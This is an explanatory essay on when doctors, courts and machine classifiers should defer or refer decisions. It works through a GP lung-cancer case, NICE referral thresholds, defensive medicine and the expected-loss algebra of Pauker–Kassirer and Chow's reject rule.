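# Declining to Decide: Referral and Deferral in Medicine, Law and AI Systems

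## What it means to decline to decide

Deferral means declining to settle a case now, whether by passing it on, waiting, or seeking more evidence. When the case goes to a named person or body that seems better placed to decide, the deferral is a referral. Abstention is broader and means giving no answer, whether or not anyone else then takes the case. Doctors, judges and forensic examiners have long had their own customs for declining to decide, and engineers now build AI systems that answer some cases and hand the rest to people. In all these fields, declining to decide can be careful or a way of dodging the work, and the two can look alike from outside.

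Cancer Research UK, a charity, teaches general practitioners (GPs, the British family doctors) with a case that shows most of the difficulty. Denise is 72 and has never smoked. She has had a dry cough for at least a month and has lost some weight. Fewer than 1 in 200 patients with a persistent cough in primary care turn out to have lung cancer, according to *The incidence of lung cancer amongst primary care chest radiograph referrals*. Denise's age and weight loss make cancer more likely, but it is still an unlikely explanation. Her GP orders a chest X-ray, which comes back normal, and tells her to return if the symptoms have not cleared up after four to six weeks.

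Nothing in that sequence amounts to a diagnosis. Most primary care consultations end without a definite one, according to *Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up*, a review of how GPs advise patients under uncertainty.

### Four different acts

Denise's GP has four options short of giving a verdict. People often confuse them, perhaps because they can all sound like "we'll see" to the patient.

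The GP can refer her to a chest specialist, who has better equipment and has seen more lung tumours. The specialist then takes over both the case and the decision. In England, GPs work from *Suspected cancer* (2015), a guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), last updated in April 2026. For lung cancer, NICE tells GPs to refer patients urgently if an X-ray suggests the disease, or if they are 40 or over and cough up blood without explanation, but Denise meets neither criterion.

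The GP can also gather more evidence and keep the case. NICE advises offering an urgent chest X-ray to anyone aged 40 or over who has two unexplained symptoms from a list that includes cough and weight loss, or just one if they have ever smoked. The GP still has to make the decision once the result arrives, and NICE says that whoever ordered the test must either take responsibility for acting on the result or explicitly pass that responsibility on. The GP also keeps the case when phoning a specialist for an opinion, which NICE suggests for doubtful cases.

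A third option is to wait and watch. Doctors call this the "test of time". Whether symptoms fade or get worse, the doctor learns something. Waiting carries a risk, and the usual protection is safety-netting, a term that Roger Neighbour introduced to general practice in 1987. In his account, the GP makes a provisional diagnosis and then asks what should happen if it is right, how to tell if it is wrong, and what to do then. Denise's four-to-six-week limit answers the second question. A randomised trial, *The effect of watchful waiting compared to immediate test ordering instructions*, studied waiting before ordering blood tests for unexplained complaints. Waiting was feasible and did not delay testing within the first six weeks, though according to the paper, the case for it also depends on how much an immediate test would have revealed.

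Finally, the GP can close the case with no finding and record in the notes that the cough is unexplained. This doesn't imply that Denise is well. Nobody is due to look again, so it is abstention without passing the decision to anyone else. A detective who files a burglary as unsolved does the same.

Confusing these acts does harm, especially when the doctor thinks they are waiting and the patient thinks the case is closed. A doctor who gives no return date and no list of warning signs has in practice closed the case. *Identifying opportunities for shared decision-making through patients' and physicians' perceptions*, a study of malpractice claims in general practice, describes disputes over watchful waiting. GPs defended it as sound practice so long as someone had arranged follow-up and the patient knew the alarm signs. Patients complained that follow-up was poor and that doctors had not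 always told them which symptoms should prompt them to return.

### What holds in the meantime

Denise gets no treatment while she waits. That is the default in her case, or what happens until somebody decides. The default does her no harm if she has a lingering virus, but she bears all the harm of going untreated if she has a tumour.

*Chest X-ray sensitivity and lung cancer outcomes* covers 2,129 lung cancer patients in Leeds who had a GP-requested X-ray in the year before diagnosis. For 376 of them, the first X-ray missed the cancer. Their median time from X-ray to diagnosis was 204 days, against 43 days for those whose X-ray had caught it. Despite the delay, doctors diagnosed 33.5% of the missed group at an early stage, compared with 29.8% of the others. This is somewhat reassuring, but the tumours that an X-ray misses may well be smaller or slower-growing, and those patients might have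 done better still with an earlier diagnosis.

In criminal courts, the default while a case is undecided can be prison. The Irish Times' *‘Serious concerns’ about bail system* (2026) put the number of people in Irish prisons in mid-July 2026 at 5,976, of whom 1,045 were on remand, meaning in custody awaiting trial or sentence. The Irish Penal Reform Trust, which campaigns on penal policy, says that three out of four people on remand in 2025 later went free without a custodial sentence. They were not necessarily innocent, since a court can convict someone and impose a fine, but for most people on remand the wait was the only imprisonment their case brought. The proportion on remand is much higher in New South Wales, at 46% of the 13,960 adults in custody in June 2026, according to *NSW Custody Statistics Quarterly update June 2026* (2026) from BOCSAR, the state's crime statistics bureau.

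The default lasts longer when the queue is longer. Solicitors Journal's *Court backlog figures show ongoing challenges* reported that the Crown Court, which tries serious crime in England and Wales, had 80,061 open cases at the end of March 2026, and that more than 22,000 had been open for over a year. Outside the criminal courts, the default is often that a person goes without something. Someone who has applied for a disability benefit lives without the money until an official rules on the claim, even if the official has conscientious reasons for wanting one more medical report.

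People choose defaults, though, and can change them without settling the case. A court that grants bail still does not know whether the defendant is guilty, but it has shifted part of the burden of waiting from the defendant to the public, who now bear whatever risk he poses. But the Trust found that courts sometimes ask for cash lodgements as low as €30, which is enough to keep a poor defendant in custody even after bail is granted.

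Referral has this problem too. If Denise takes a specialist's appointment, somebody else waits longer for one, and the further tests carry their own risks.

### Counting the errors

Whether deferral is worthwhile despite these drawbacks depends on how often a decision made today would miss a condition or fact that is present (a false negative) or find one that is absent (a false positive). The table shows 100 hypothetical patients who all have a chest X-ray, 20 of whom have lung cancer.

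| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray looks suspicious | 15 | 8 (false positives) | 23 |
| X-ray looks clear | 5 (false negatives) | 72 | 77 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, here 72 out of 80, or 90%.

Both rates are close to those measured in practice. *Estimating lung cancer risk from chest X-ray and symptoms* (Bradley, Hatton and colleagues, 2020) followed up 8,996 X-rays from a Leeds service that let people over 50 with symptoms request an X-ray without seeing a GP. Doctors diagnosed lung cancer within a year in 114 cases, and the X-ray had looked suspicious in 86 of them, a sensitivity of 75.4%. Specificity was 90.2%.

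The table uses 20 cancers per 100 patients to make counting easy, but the Leeds rate was 1.3%, which changes what a result means even though the test is the same. About two in three suspicious X-rays in the table point to a real cancer, compared with 86 of 953, or one in eleven, in Leeds. A clear X-ray was much more reassuring in Leeds, where only 28 of 8,043 clear results preceded a cancer diagnosis within the year. That is about 1 in 290, compared with 1 in 15 in the table. So a chest X-ray misses a quarter of lung cancers, but a patient with a clear one is still very unlikely to have the disease. A GP needs to remember both facts to treat Denise well. Bradley, Nicholson and Funston (2021), in *Interpreting negative test results when assessing cancer risk in general practice*, describe her position, in which the test is negative and some concern remains, but the criteria for urgent referral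 are not met.

These measures are less precise than their decimal places suggest. When the Leeds researchers counted cancers over two years instead of one, sensitivity fell to 63%, but some of the extra tumours counted as misses may not have existed on the day of the X-ray. The researchers also coded every written report as positive or negative, so the table doesn't show any doubt that the radiologist expressed.

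Calibration is the agreement between the confidence a person or system states and how often the answer is right. Suppose a doctor gives each of 100 patients a 20% chance of having cancer, and 20 of them have it. She is perfectly calibrated, but her estimates don't help identify which patients are more likely to have cancer. Her colleague looks at the X-rays and gives a 65% chance to the 23 patients with suspicious ones and a 6.5% chance to the 77 with clear ones. If 15 patients in the first group and 5 in the second have cancer, he is just as well calibrated, and his estimates are far more useful because they separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

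Poor calibration is especially damaging to deferral, because anyone weighing the downsides of deciding against those of handing the case on has to start from a probability. A doctor who puts a risk at 1% when it is really 6.5% will, without feeling any doubt, send home people she would have kept under watch had she known the true figure.

### Caution and cover

Deferral protects the person who defers as well as the person whose case it is. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.* (the initials stand for "cover your ass"), define a defensive decision as one in which a manager believes that one option is best for the organisation but deliberately picks another for self-protection. Their example is a manager who has already decided what to do but hires a consulting firm to take the blame if the plan fails. This looks like a referral, with outside experts and a report, but the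 consultants' answer will not change what the manager does. By contrast, when a GP is unsure whether Denise's weight loss calls for a specialist and rings one to ask, the answer may change what happens to her.

That test catches the crude cases, but many are mixed. *Defensive healthcare practice* (Lorenc, Khouja and colleagues, 2024), a review of 17 interview and similar studies, quotes a British doctor who refers some women to a breast clinic partly because, if he reassured one and she came back six months later with cancer, "it's not going to look good in court". He is afraid for himself, but the clinic might still find a tumour. The reviewers concede that what one clinician calls defensive another may call proper caution. They also found that doctors who order needless tests are usually more afraid of missing something than of being sued. A better question for this doctor is whether he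 would still refer the woman if nobody could ever trace the missed cancer back to him, though only he can answer that, and perhaps not reliably.

Most of the evidence therefore comes from self-reports. Artinger and colleagues surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration, who said on average that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been defensive. The surveys of doctors are weaker. *The influence of fears of perceived legal consequences on general practitioners' practice* (Goetz, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2024) reports that 40% of 413 German GPs said they sent patients for radiology without medical need once a month. However, only 2% of the GPs invited had replied, and those with legal worries may have been more likely to do so. *Defensive medicine practices and workplace violence among physicians in tertiary healthcare settings* reports that 82.9%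 of 340 physicians surveyed in the Egyptian city of Zagazig said they had arranged unnecessary referrals at some point in their careers. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of a national rate, but both surveys show that some doctors make referrals they themselves think unnecessary, so this is not only a judgment made by critics.

One sign of responsible deferral that outsiders can see is that someone is still in charge of the case. Under NICE's rule about test results, the GP who ordered an X-ray remains responsible for the result until another named person takes over. A defensive referral achieves its purpose once the sender no longer has the case, even if nobody else has accepted it.

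### Why medicine and law

Medicine and law are useful to compare because they differ in whether the decision-maker can pass the decision to someone else. A GP can usually refer a patient to a specialist, who can refer again, so the temptation is to refer too often. A trial judge usually must rule, however thin the evidence. Sending both parties home without an answer would in effect decide the case for whichever of them the default favours. Courts have therefore had to settle in advance who loses when the evidence falls short, whereas a doctor can often order another test. A forensic examiner testifying in court has something like the doctor's freedom. The examiner can report that a comparison is "inconclusive", meaning that the evidence supports neither a match nor an exclusion, and the judge or jury must then reach a verdict without the examiner's help.

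## Working out when to defer

A GP who can always ask someone else needs a way to decide when to do so. The usual method is to assign a loss to each kind of error, calculate the average loss for each option, and choose the option with the lowest. Deferral is the best option when the probability of illness falls in a middle range, called the deferral band, where the doctor is not confident enough either to send the patient home or to start treatment. Finding the edges of the band takes a few lines of algebra, but agreeing on the losses is much harder.

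### The basic rule

Suppose a doctor can dismiss a patient, act (for example, by starting treatment) or defer by sending the patient to a reviewer. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. C(miss) is the loss from dismissing someone who has it, and C(false alarm) is the loss from treating someone who doesn't. Both measure how much worse things turn out than if the doctor had decided correctly, so a correct decision has zero loss, even if it leads to an unpleasant operation. Any consistent unit works.

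If the doctor dismisses 100 patients who each have a 5% chance of disease, about five of them are ill, and the average cost per patient is 0.05 × C(miss). The same reasoning works at any probability:

- Dismissing costs p × C(miss).
- Acting costs (1 − p) × C(false alarm).
- Deferring costs d, which covers the reviewer's time, the patient's trouble and anything else that handing the case on uses up.

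If the reviewer is always right and answers at once, deferring has a lower expected loss than dismissing when d is less than p × C(miss), that is, when p is above d / C(miss). It has a lower expected loss than acting when d is less than (1 − p) × C(false alarm), that is, when p is below 1 − d / C(false alarm). The deferral band lies between those two probabilities.

Suppose a missed case does 100 units of harm, a false alarm 10 and a deferral 2. The band for deferral then runs from 2/100, or 0.02, to 1 − 2/10, or 0.80. The doctor should dismiss patients with less than a 2% chance of disease, treat those with more than an 80% chance, and refer everyone in between.

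The band is lopsided because a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. A 2% chance of disease is enough to justify a referral, but at 81% the doctor should treat without referring, even though almost one in five such patients is healthy. The Leeds patients with a clear X-ray (a risk of about 0.3%) fall far below the band, and those with a suspicious one (about 9%) fall well inside it. NICE uses a threshold of this kind, a 3% risk of cancer, as a guide for urgent referral.

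A doctor who cannot defer needs only one cut-off, the probability at which dismissing and acting have the same expected loss. This is C(false alarm) / (C(miss) + C(false alarm)), which is 10/110, or about 0.091, in the example. (A court's standard of proof is a cut-off of this sort.) At the cut-off, both choices have an expected loss of 9.09, and at any other probability the better choice has a lower one. Even a perfect answer can therefore reduce the expected loss by at most 9.09, so deferring is never worthwhile once d exceeds that. The band in which deferring is worthwhile shrinks quickly as d rises. It runs from 0.05 to 0.50 when d is 5, but only from 0.08 to 0.20 when d is 8.

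Doubt alone doesn't justify a deferral. A doctor who is very unsure about a patient may still do best to decide if the burden of referral, d, is large enough. That burden can also change with how often doctors refer. If every GP refers everyone in the band where referral is the better choice, and the clinic's queue grows, d rises and some of those patients no longer belong in the band.

### When the reviewer is fallible or slow

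Now suppose that the reviewer is a specialist with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, who charges 1 per case and whose advice the doctor always follows. The cost of deferring has three parts:

- The review fee is 1.
- The specialist wrongly clears a tenth of the patients who are ill, which costs p × 0.1 × 100, or 10p.
- The specialist wrongly recommends treatment for a tenth of those who are healthy, which costs (1 − p) × 0.1 × 10, or 1 − p.

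These add up to 2 + 9p. In the teaching notes *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, Kohn (2009) evaluates a diagnostic test in the same way, by adding its fee to the losses from misses and false alarms.

The edges of the band are again the points where two options have the same expected loss. For deferring and dismissing, this happens when 2 + 9p = 100p, so the bottom is 2/91, or about 0.022. For deferring and acting, it happens when 2 + 9p = 10(1 − p), so the top is 8/19, or about 0.42. Allowing for the specialist's mistakes barely changes the bottom but lowers the top by almost half.

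Waiting for the specialist may also do harm. If each ill patient loses 10 through the delay, the average loss from deferring rises by 10p to 2 + 19p. The band in which deferring is best now runs from about 0.025 to 0.28. The table gives the average loss from each choice at several probabilities.

| Chance of disease | Dismiss | Act | Defer to a perfect reviewer | Defer to a fallible one | Defer to a fallible, slow one |
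|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 9.9 | 2 | 2.09 | 2.19 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 9.5 | 2 | 2.45 | 2.95 |
| 0.20 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| 0.35 | 35 | 6.5 | 2 | 5.15 | 8.65 |
| 0.60 | 60 | 4 | 2 | 7.4 | 13.4 |
| 0.90 | 90 | 1 | 2 | 10.1 | 19.1 |

When the probability of illness is 0.60, a perfect specialist would be well worth consulting, but referring patients to a fallible one is worse than treating them all. Of 100 patients, 60 are ill and 40 are healthy. Treating all 100 produces 40 false alarms, for a total loss of 400. Referring them all spares 36 of the healthy patients an unnecessary treatment, but the specialist sends home six ill patients, and those misses alone add a loss of 600.

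The band shrinks most at the top for two reasons. First, the added losses fall mainly on people who are ill, and they are more common at the top. Delay adds an average loss of only 0.2 per patient when p is 0.02, but 8 when p is 0.80. Second, the doctor's alternative to referral is dismissal at the bottom and treatment at the top. The expected loss from dismissal rises by 1 for every extra percentage point of risk, so a small increase in the loss from referral is soon offset. The expected loss from treatment falls by only 0.1 per percentage point, so a similar increase rules out referral for many more patients. Even a flat increase in d from 2 to 3 moves the bottom from 0.02 to 0.03 and the top from 0.80 to 0.70.

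This depends on a miss being worse than a false alarm. If the two costs are swapped, as they might be for someone who thinks convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one, the same fallible reviewer gives a band from 0.58 to 0.98, narrowed from the bottom.

The formula also works for the other kinds of deferral open to Denise's GP. Waiting four weeks costs almost nothing in fees, but the delay may do a good deal of harm, and a cough that fades is weaker evidence than a specialist's opinion. In principle, a GP could use the patient's probability of disease to work out the combined expense and harm of waiting, testing and referring, and choose the option with the lowest total.

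### Where the rule came from

Two groups of people arrived at this rule separately, one by thinking about patients and the other by thinking about cheques.

In the medical version, from a 1975 paper by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, a doctor must either treat or not treat, with no further test available. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi (1999), in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, write that the model assumes the patient either has one particular illness or doesn't, an effective treatment exists, and the patient loses a finite benefit if ill and untreated or suffers a finite harm if healthy and treated. The treatment threshold is then 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the net harm of treating someone who isn't. Setting B to 100 and H to 10 gives 0.091, the single cut-off from the worked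 example.

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of a test, which split the single threshold in two. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worth doing only between the two, and its result then determines the treatment. The two thresholds are the bottom and top of the deferral band, and Pauker and Kassirer calculated them from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. Part of the method's appeal was its simplicity, since full mathematical models of a decision are often too complicated and time-consuming for a clinic, as Edgell, McCabe and LaJoie point out in *Two Dimension Threshold Model for Medical Decision Making*.

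Doctors haven't widely adopted even the simple version. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives one reason, which is that the calculated thresholds have seemed implausibly far from those doctors actually use. There is some evidence that doctors' choices at least move in the direction the model predicts. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 physicians written cases, some of them about a patient with a 50% chance of a blood clot in the lung. The benefit of treatment was ten times its harm, three times its harm or equal to it, which puts the threshold at 9%, 25% or 50%. Fewer physicians chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm fell.

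The test was fairly easy because the researchers stated the benefits and harms and, in the first case of each series, the probability above which treatment was justified. Most participants (71%) also said they understood formal decision analysis. Even so, a model that allowed for intuition and the doctor's anticipated regret predicted the answers better than one based only on expected benefits and harms. A doctor may regret a harmful treatment more than a missed disease, or the reverse, and the difference in regret may not match the difference in harm to the patient.

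The engineering version is older. In 1957, C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation, a maker of business machines, was working on the automatic reading of numerals printed in magnetic ink. A worn or smudged character may look like two different numerals. Chow gave a weight to each kind of misreading, to each correct reading and to rejection, and designed a system that would choose the reading, or rejection, with the lowest expected loss. The weights can differ between misreadings. In Chow's example, taking a four for an asterisk may be less serious than taking it for a nine, presumably because somebody would notice an asterisk in the middle of a sum of money.

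By 1970 Chow was at IBM and had a simpler form of the rule, in which all errors count equally. The machine should reject a character when the probability of its most likely reading is below 1 − t, where t is the penalty for rejecting on a scale from 0 for a correct reading to 1 for an error. A rejected character goes to a second scan or to a person. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), a collection edited by Ashok Agrawala, reprints both papers.

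With only two possible answers, Chow's rule gives a rejection band from t to 1 − t. If t is 0.2, the machine should answer when it is more than 80% sure of either one. If t is above one half, it should never reject, because the likelier of two answers is always at least 50% likely. This is the basic rule with equal error costs, where t is d divided by the cost of an error. But because t is a single number, anyone who uses it has to factor in the mistakes of the person who takes over the rejected cases, and those mistakes are easy to leave out.

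Chow also worked out how many rejections it takes to remove an error. Rejecting doubtful readings removes some correct ones along with the wrong ones. When t is 0.2, the borderline cases the machine rejects have an 80% chance of being correct. Passing 100 of those to a person prevents 20 errors, but the person also spends time on 80 cases that the machine had right. If t is 0.02, preventing a single error takes 50 rejections. The first few rejections therefore prevent the most errors per case, and removing the last few errors takes a great many rejections, which Chow said was also the common experience in practice.

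Machine-learning researchers still start from this rule. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) treats it as the optimal way to reject, then compares another method with it. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it with a rejection cost that varies from case to case, as in the worked example when a referral costs 2 + 9p.

### Whether the answer could change anything

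The value of information is the expected loss from the best decision available now minus the expected loss from deciding after more evidence arrives. A test or referral is worth having only if this value exceeds its price. The value is zero if no possible result would change what the doctor does.

If a patient has a 20% chance of disease and we ignore the delay, the best immediate decision is to treat, at an expected cost of 8. Following the fallible specialist's opinion has an expected cost of 2.8 before the fee. The opinion is therefore worth 5.2, so a fee of 1 is good value.

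Among 100 patients with a 60% chance of disease, the specialist clears 42, of whom six are ill. A cleared patient therefore still has a 14% chance of disease, which is above the 9.1% cut-off for treatment. The doctor should treat the patient regardless of the specialist's opinion, so there is no reason to ask for it, even if it is free. The same calculation across all probabilities shows that a free opinion from this specialist is useful only when the chance of disease is between about 1.1% and 47%. The fee narrows this range to between 2.2% and 42%.

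The value of a test depends less on how far it shifts a probability than on whether the shift crosses a threshold for treatment. In an example published by the National Academies, the American scientific advisory bodies, a patient with typical angina (chest pain that comes on with exertion) has a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises this to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Many physicians would decide that the test changes too little to be worthwhile for diagnosis, and they would be right if the treatment makes sense at both 76% and 98%. But if the treatment is risky and worthwhile only above 80%, a normal result would change the decision, so the test could be valuable.

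A manager who hires consultants after making up his mind is paying for information that has no value, at least to the organisation. A referral can be useless for the same reason, even when it is sincere. A GP may want a second opinion on a patient she would treat the same way whatever the answer, so the wait does not improve the patient's care.

### Whose costs?

The obvious objection is that nobody knows that a missed cancer should count as 100 and a needless treatment as 10. People disagree about such numbers, and some find it distasteful to write them down. Gouvernet and colleagues say that clinicians are reluctant to let costs influence treatment at all, probably because they fear someone will choose a worse treatment to save money.

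Doctors who disagree about a cost may still agree about a patient. Suppose one doctor thinks a miss costs 50 and another thinks it costs 200, while they agree on everything else in the basic example. The bottom of the band is 0.04 for the first doctor and 0.01 for the second, and the top is 0.80 for both, so they disagree only about patients with a risk between 1% and 4%. A similar dispute over false alarms would affect more people. If one doctor puts the cost at 5 and the other at 20, the top of the band is 0.60 for the first and 0.90 for the second. Trying a range of values like this is called sensitivity analysis, and Gouvernet and colleagues note that Pauker and Kassirer proposed it for this problem in 1975.

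It can also help to ask indirectly how much worse one error is than the other. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* recommends asking a doctor for the largest number of patients they would send for biopsy to find one cancer. If the answer is eleven, the doctor accepts ten needless biopsies for each cancer found, the same ten-to-one ratio as in the worked example. Because the answer is subjective, the next step is to plot the results over a range of reasonable ratios and see whether a test or model does more good than harm at all of them.

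A harder problem is that the losses fall on different people. The patient bears the harm of a missed disease, other patients bear part of the harm of a longer queue, and taxpayers or insurers pay the fee. If a GP considers only her own losses, and counts the trouble of a referral as 0.1 and the errors still as 100 and 10, her band runs from 0.001 to 0.99. She then refers nearly everybody, which is defensive medicine even though she has followed the rule correctly. The rule allows this, so somebody has to decide whose losses count before applying it.

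Patients may also have their own views on how bad each outcome would be. Djulbegovic and colleagues (2018) include a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. If Denise thought an unnecessary operation was twice as bad as her doctor did, the harm of a false alarm would rise from 10 to 20. The treatment cut-off without deferral would rise from 0.091 to 0.167, and the top of the deferral band from 0.80 to 0.90. The bottom would stay at 0.02, because a patient the doctor dismisses can't suffer a false alarm.

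Adding up costs across people also raises a question of fairness. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 1.5% chance of disease. Dismissing them all costs 1,500, because 15 people lose 100 each. Referring them all costs 2,000, because 1,000 people lose 2 each. The rule therefore favours dismissal, but many would think it reasonable to put 1,000 people to slight trouble to save 15 from a disaster. Someone who holds that view can give severe harms more weight by raising C(miss). The rule then applies that weight consistently, but people must choose the weight themselves. This may be why, as Gouvernet and colleagues observe, people accept such methods more readily for health programmes than for decisions about individuals.

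### Which probabilities?

The rule also requires the probability that the patient has the disease, which doctors are not good at estimating. Teaching material from the University of California, San Francisco describes clinicians' estimates as variable, inconsistent and sometimes irrational. Even when doctors know the probability of disease before a test, they tend to update it wrongly after seeing the result.

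But the doctor only needs to know which side of the threshold the probability is on, not the exact number. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point about Chow's rule. If the threshold for answering is 80%, the decision is the same whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. Someone can be good at judging whether a case is above the threshold without being good at estimating probabilities. There is a hint of this in the UCSF material, according to which asking clinicians for a decision instead of a probability may reduce the variation between them, though they could all be making the same mistake.

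Errors near an edge of the referral band do matter. Dismissing a patient whose risk is 6.5% because it looks like 1% leads to an average loss of 6.5, compared with 2 for a referral. If the doctor had instead overestimated the risk at 20%, she would still have correctly referred the patient. When the band is wide, errors about patients in the middle of it are less likely to change the decision, so inaccurate estimates do the most damage when referral carries a high loss and the band is narrow.

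The same problem arises for machines. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) uses neither probabilities nor costs, and instead limits how often the system may reject a case. This is practical where a clinic can take only so many referrals a week. But whoever sets the limit still makes a judgment about costs, which may be harder for others to see and challenge. Getting trustworthy probabilities from an AI model is a separate and large problem.

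In the basic rule, p is the chance that a patient has the disease, and it is separate from the harm the disease would do. Djulbegovic and colleagues (2018) point out that the two overlap when doctors define the disease by the event they want to prevent. For example, a patient who has had a blood clot may take a blood thinner to avoid another one. If p is the chance of another clot and the harm of missing the disease is also based on that chance, the calculation counts the same risk twice. They propose treating the underlying condition as certain and setting a threshold for the risk of the future event. If the drug prevents 80% of new clots and causes an equally serious bleed in 2% of patients, it is worth taking when the risk of a new clot is above 2% / 80%, or 2.5%.

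### Tests that give more than yes or no

Mungan (2026), in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, objects to how people calculate the band. Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds treat a test as having one fixed sensitivity and specificity, as if it could only come back positive or negative. But many tests give a number or a grade, and somebody chooses the cutoff for a positive result. The best cutoff depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Holding the cutoff fixed makes the test look less useful than it is, so the bottom of the band comes out too high, the top too low, or both.

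The fallible specialist can illustrate this. Suppose that the report comes in four grades instead of two, with the following made-up frequencies.

| Specialist's report | Patients who are ill | Patients who are healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1% | 60% |
| Probably clear | 9% | 30% |
| Probably disease | 30% | 9% |
| Disease | 60% | 1% |

If the doctor treats everyone with one of the bottom two reports, sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, as before, and referral without delay is the best choice for probabilities between 0.022 and 0.42. But a doctor whose patient has a 50% chance of disease should need stronger evidence before withholding treatment. She can treat unless the report is "clear". Sensitivity is then 99% and specificity 60%, and the expected cost of referring is 5 − 3p. For her patient that is 3.5, compared with 5 for treating at once and 6.5 for referring under the fixed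 cut-off. Under this stricter rule, referral is better than treating at once up to a probability of 0.71.

At the other end, a doctor whose patient is very unlikely to be ill can decide to treat only if the report is "disease". This lowers the bottom of the band from 0.022 to 0.018. The graded report widens the band at both ends, although the specialist is no better at the job than before.

Mungan's argument is mathematical and doesn't establish that doctors test too little overall. A doctor who orders scans out of fear may test too much however the threshold is calculated. The underlying point about graded results is not especially controversial, though. A textbook chapter from UCSF warns that making such tests yes-or-no "is often a bad idea". The point also matters for referral, because a specialist who writes only "no cancer found" leaves out a distinction that the GP could have used.

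If a fuller report arrives too late, it helps little with patients who are likely to be ill. When each patient who is ill again loses 10 through delay, the four-grade report raises the top of the band only from 0.28 to 0.29.

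## Referring a patient

England officially sets the lower limit of the deferral band for suspected cancer. A GP should refer a patient urgently when the symptoms carry at least about a 3% risk of cancer, and the hospital should then diagnose or rule out cancer within 28 days. GPs referred 2.4 million patients this way in 2019/20, so there are good records of what happens to referred patients and some evidence about those who aren't referred.

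The rule adds to a more general duty. The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, tells them in *Good medical practice* (2024) to "recognise and work within the limits of your competence" and to refer a patient to another suitable practitioner when that serves the patient's needs. This guidance gives no percentages, which come from NICE instead.

### Where the 3% comes from

Before 2015 the threshold was about 5%, according to *The impact of changing risk thresholds on the number of people* (Moore, Price and colleagues, 2021). That figure simplifies slightly, since NICE's own guideline group found a "disparate range" of risks in the older guidance, as reported by Pulse, a magazine for GPs. The group used its judgment, rather than a calculation from measured costs, to settle on 3% as a balance between investigating more people and the danger of overwhelming hospitals or over-investigating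 patients.

A 3% threshold still implies a judgment about how many unneeded referrals are worth making to avoid one missed cancer. Of 100 patients with a 3% risk, three have cancer and 97 don't. If referring them all is only just worthwhile, the benefit to the three must equal the trouble and expense to the 97. One missed cancer is therefore as bad as about 32 unneeded referrals (0.97/0.03). The formula in the last section gives 33 because it also counts the trouble of referral for the patients who have cancer. At the old threshold of 5%, the ratio was 19. Anyone who thinks 32 is too low should favour a lower threshold, such as 1%, where the ratio would be 99.

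"Missed" here means only that the GP didn't refer the patient urgently. She may still get a diagnosis later by another route, but she loses time and, in some cases, the chance of a cure.

Moore and colleagues worked out what a lower threshold would do to the numbers. They searched the 2016 GP records of 150,921 people in England aged 40 or over for symptoms and test results linked to 11 common cancers. At the 3% threshold, 5,682 people per 100,000 qualified for urgent investigation. At 2% the figure rose to 6,156, an increase of only 8%. At 1% it jumped to 12,932. (Moore and colleagues call this a 136% increase, but their own rates work out at about 128%.)

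The jump comes largely from vague stomach and bowel symptoms, which are very common but only weakly suggest cancer. In the sample, 211 people qualified for investigation of the gullet or stomach at a 3% threshold, and 5,044 did at 1%. GPs have no simple test for those cancers, so the extra patients would all need a hospital to put a camera down their throats. A 2% threshold looks manageable by comparison, though the true increases may be larger because the coded records miss some symptoms. The researchers also warn against assuming that 8% more investigation would bring 8% more early diagnoses.

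NICE kept the 3% figure when it revised the guideline on 15 April 2026. The revision, now in force, changed the rules for ovarian cancer, womb cancer and unexplained weight loss. On 24 April, a health minister told Parliament that NICE had no current plans for another update (Ahmed, 2026, *Bowel Cancer*).

The weight-loss change matters to Denise, the 72-year-old with the cough. NICE now tells GPs to look for other clues to which cancer is most likely, and to offer urgent investigation or a referral. This applies to people aged 60 or over who have lost more than 5% of their weight within six months without explanation. If Denise weighed 70 kg in the winter, that means a loss of more than 3.5 kg. Her clear chest X-ray doesn't rule out cancer, because weight loss can also be a sign of cancer elsewhere, such as in the bowel, pancreas or kidney. The evidence for the new rule was a single study,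 which found a cancer risk of 3% or more in this group. The committee rated the evidence as low certainty but thought the study was well conducted.

### From the consulting room to the clinic

GPs rarely need to work out a percentage themselves, because NICE has converted the research into lists of symptoms, ages and test results that they can check the patient against. The checklist for moles is the most explicit. It gives two points each for a change in size, an irregular shape and an irregular colour, and one point each for a width of 7 mm or more, inflammation, oozing and a change in sensation. A mole that scores three or more needs an urgent referral, so one that has grown and feels different qualifies, but one that is only inflamed and oozing doesn't.

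A list of this kind treats everyone on it alike, although their risks differ. NICE has begun to correct for this. GPs used to arrange a scan for ovarian cancer when a protein in the blood, CA125, reached 35 units, whatever the woman's age. Since April 2026 the cut-off for women in their sixties has been 24, so a 65-year-old with a reading of 28 now gets a scan she would not have been given before.

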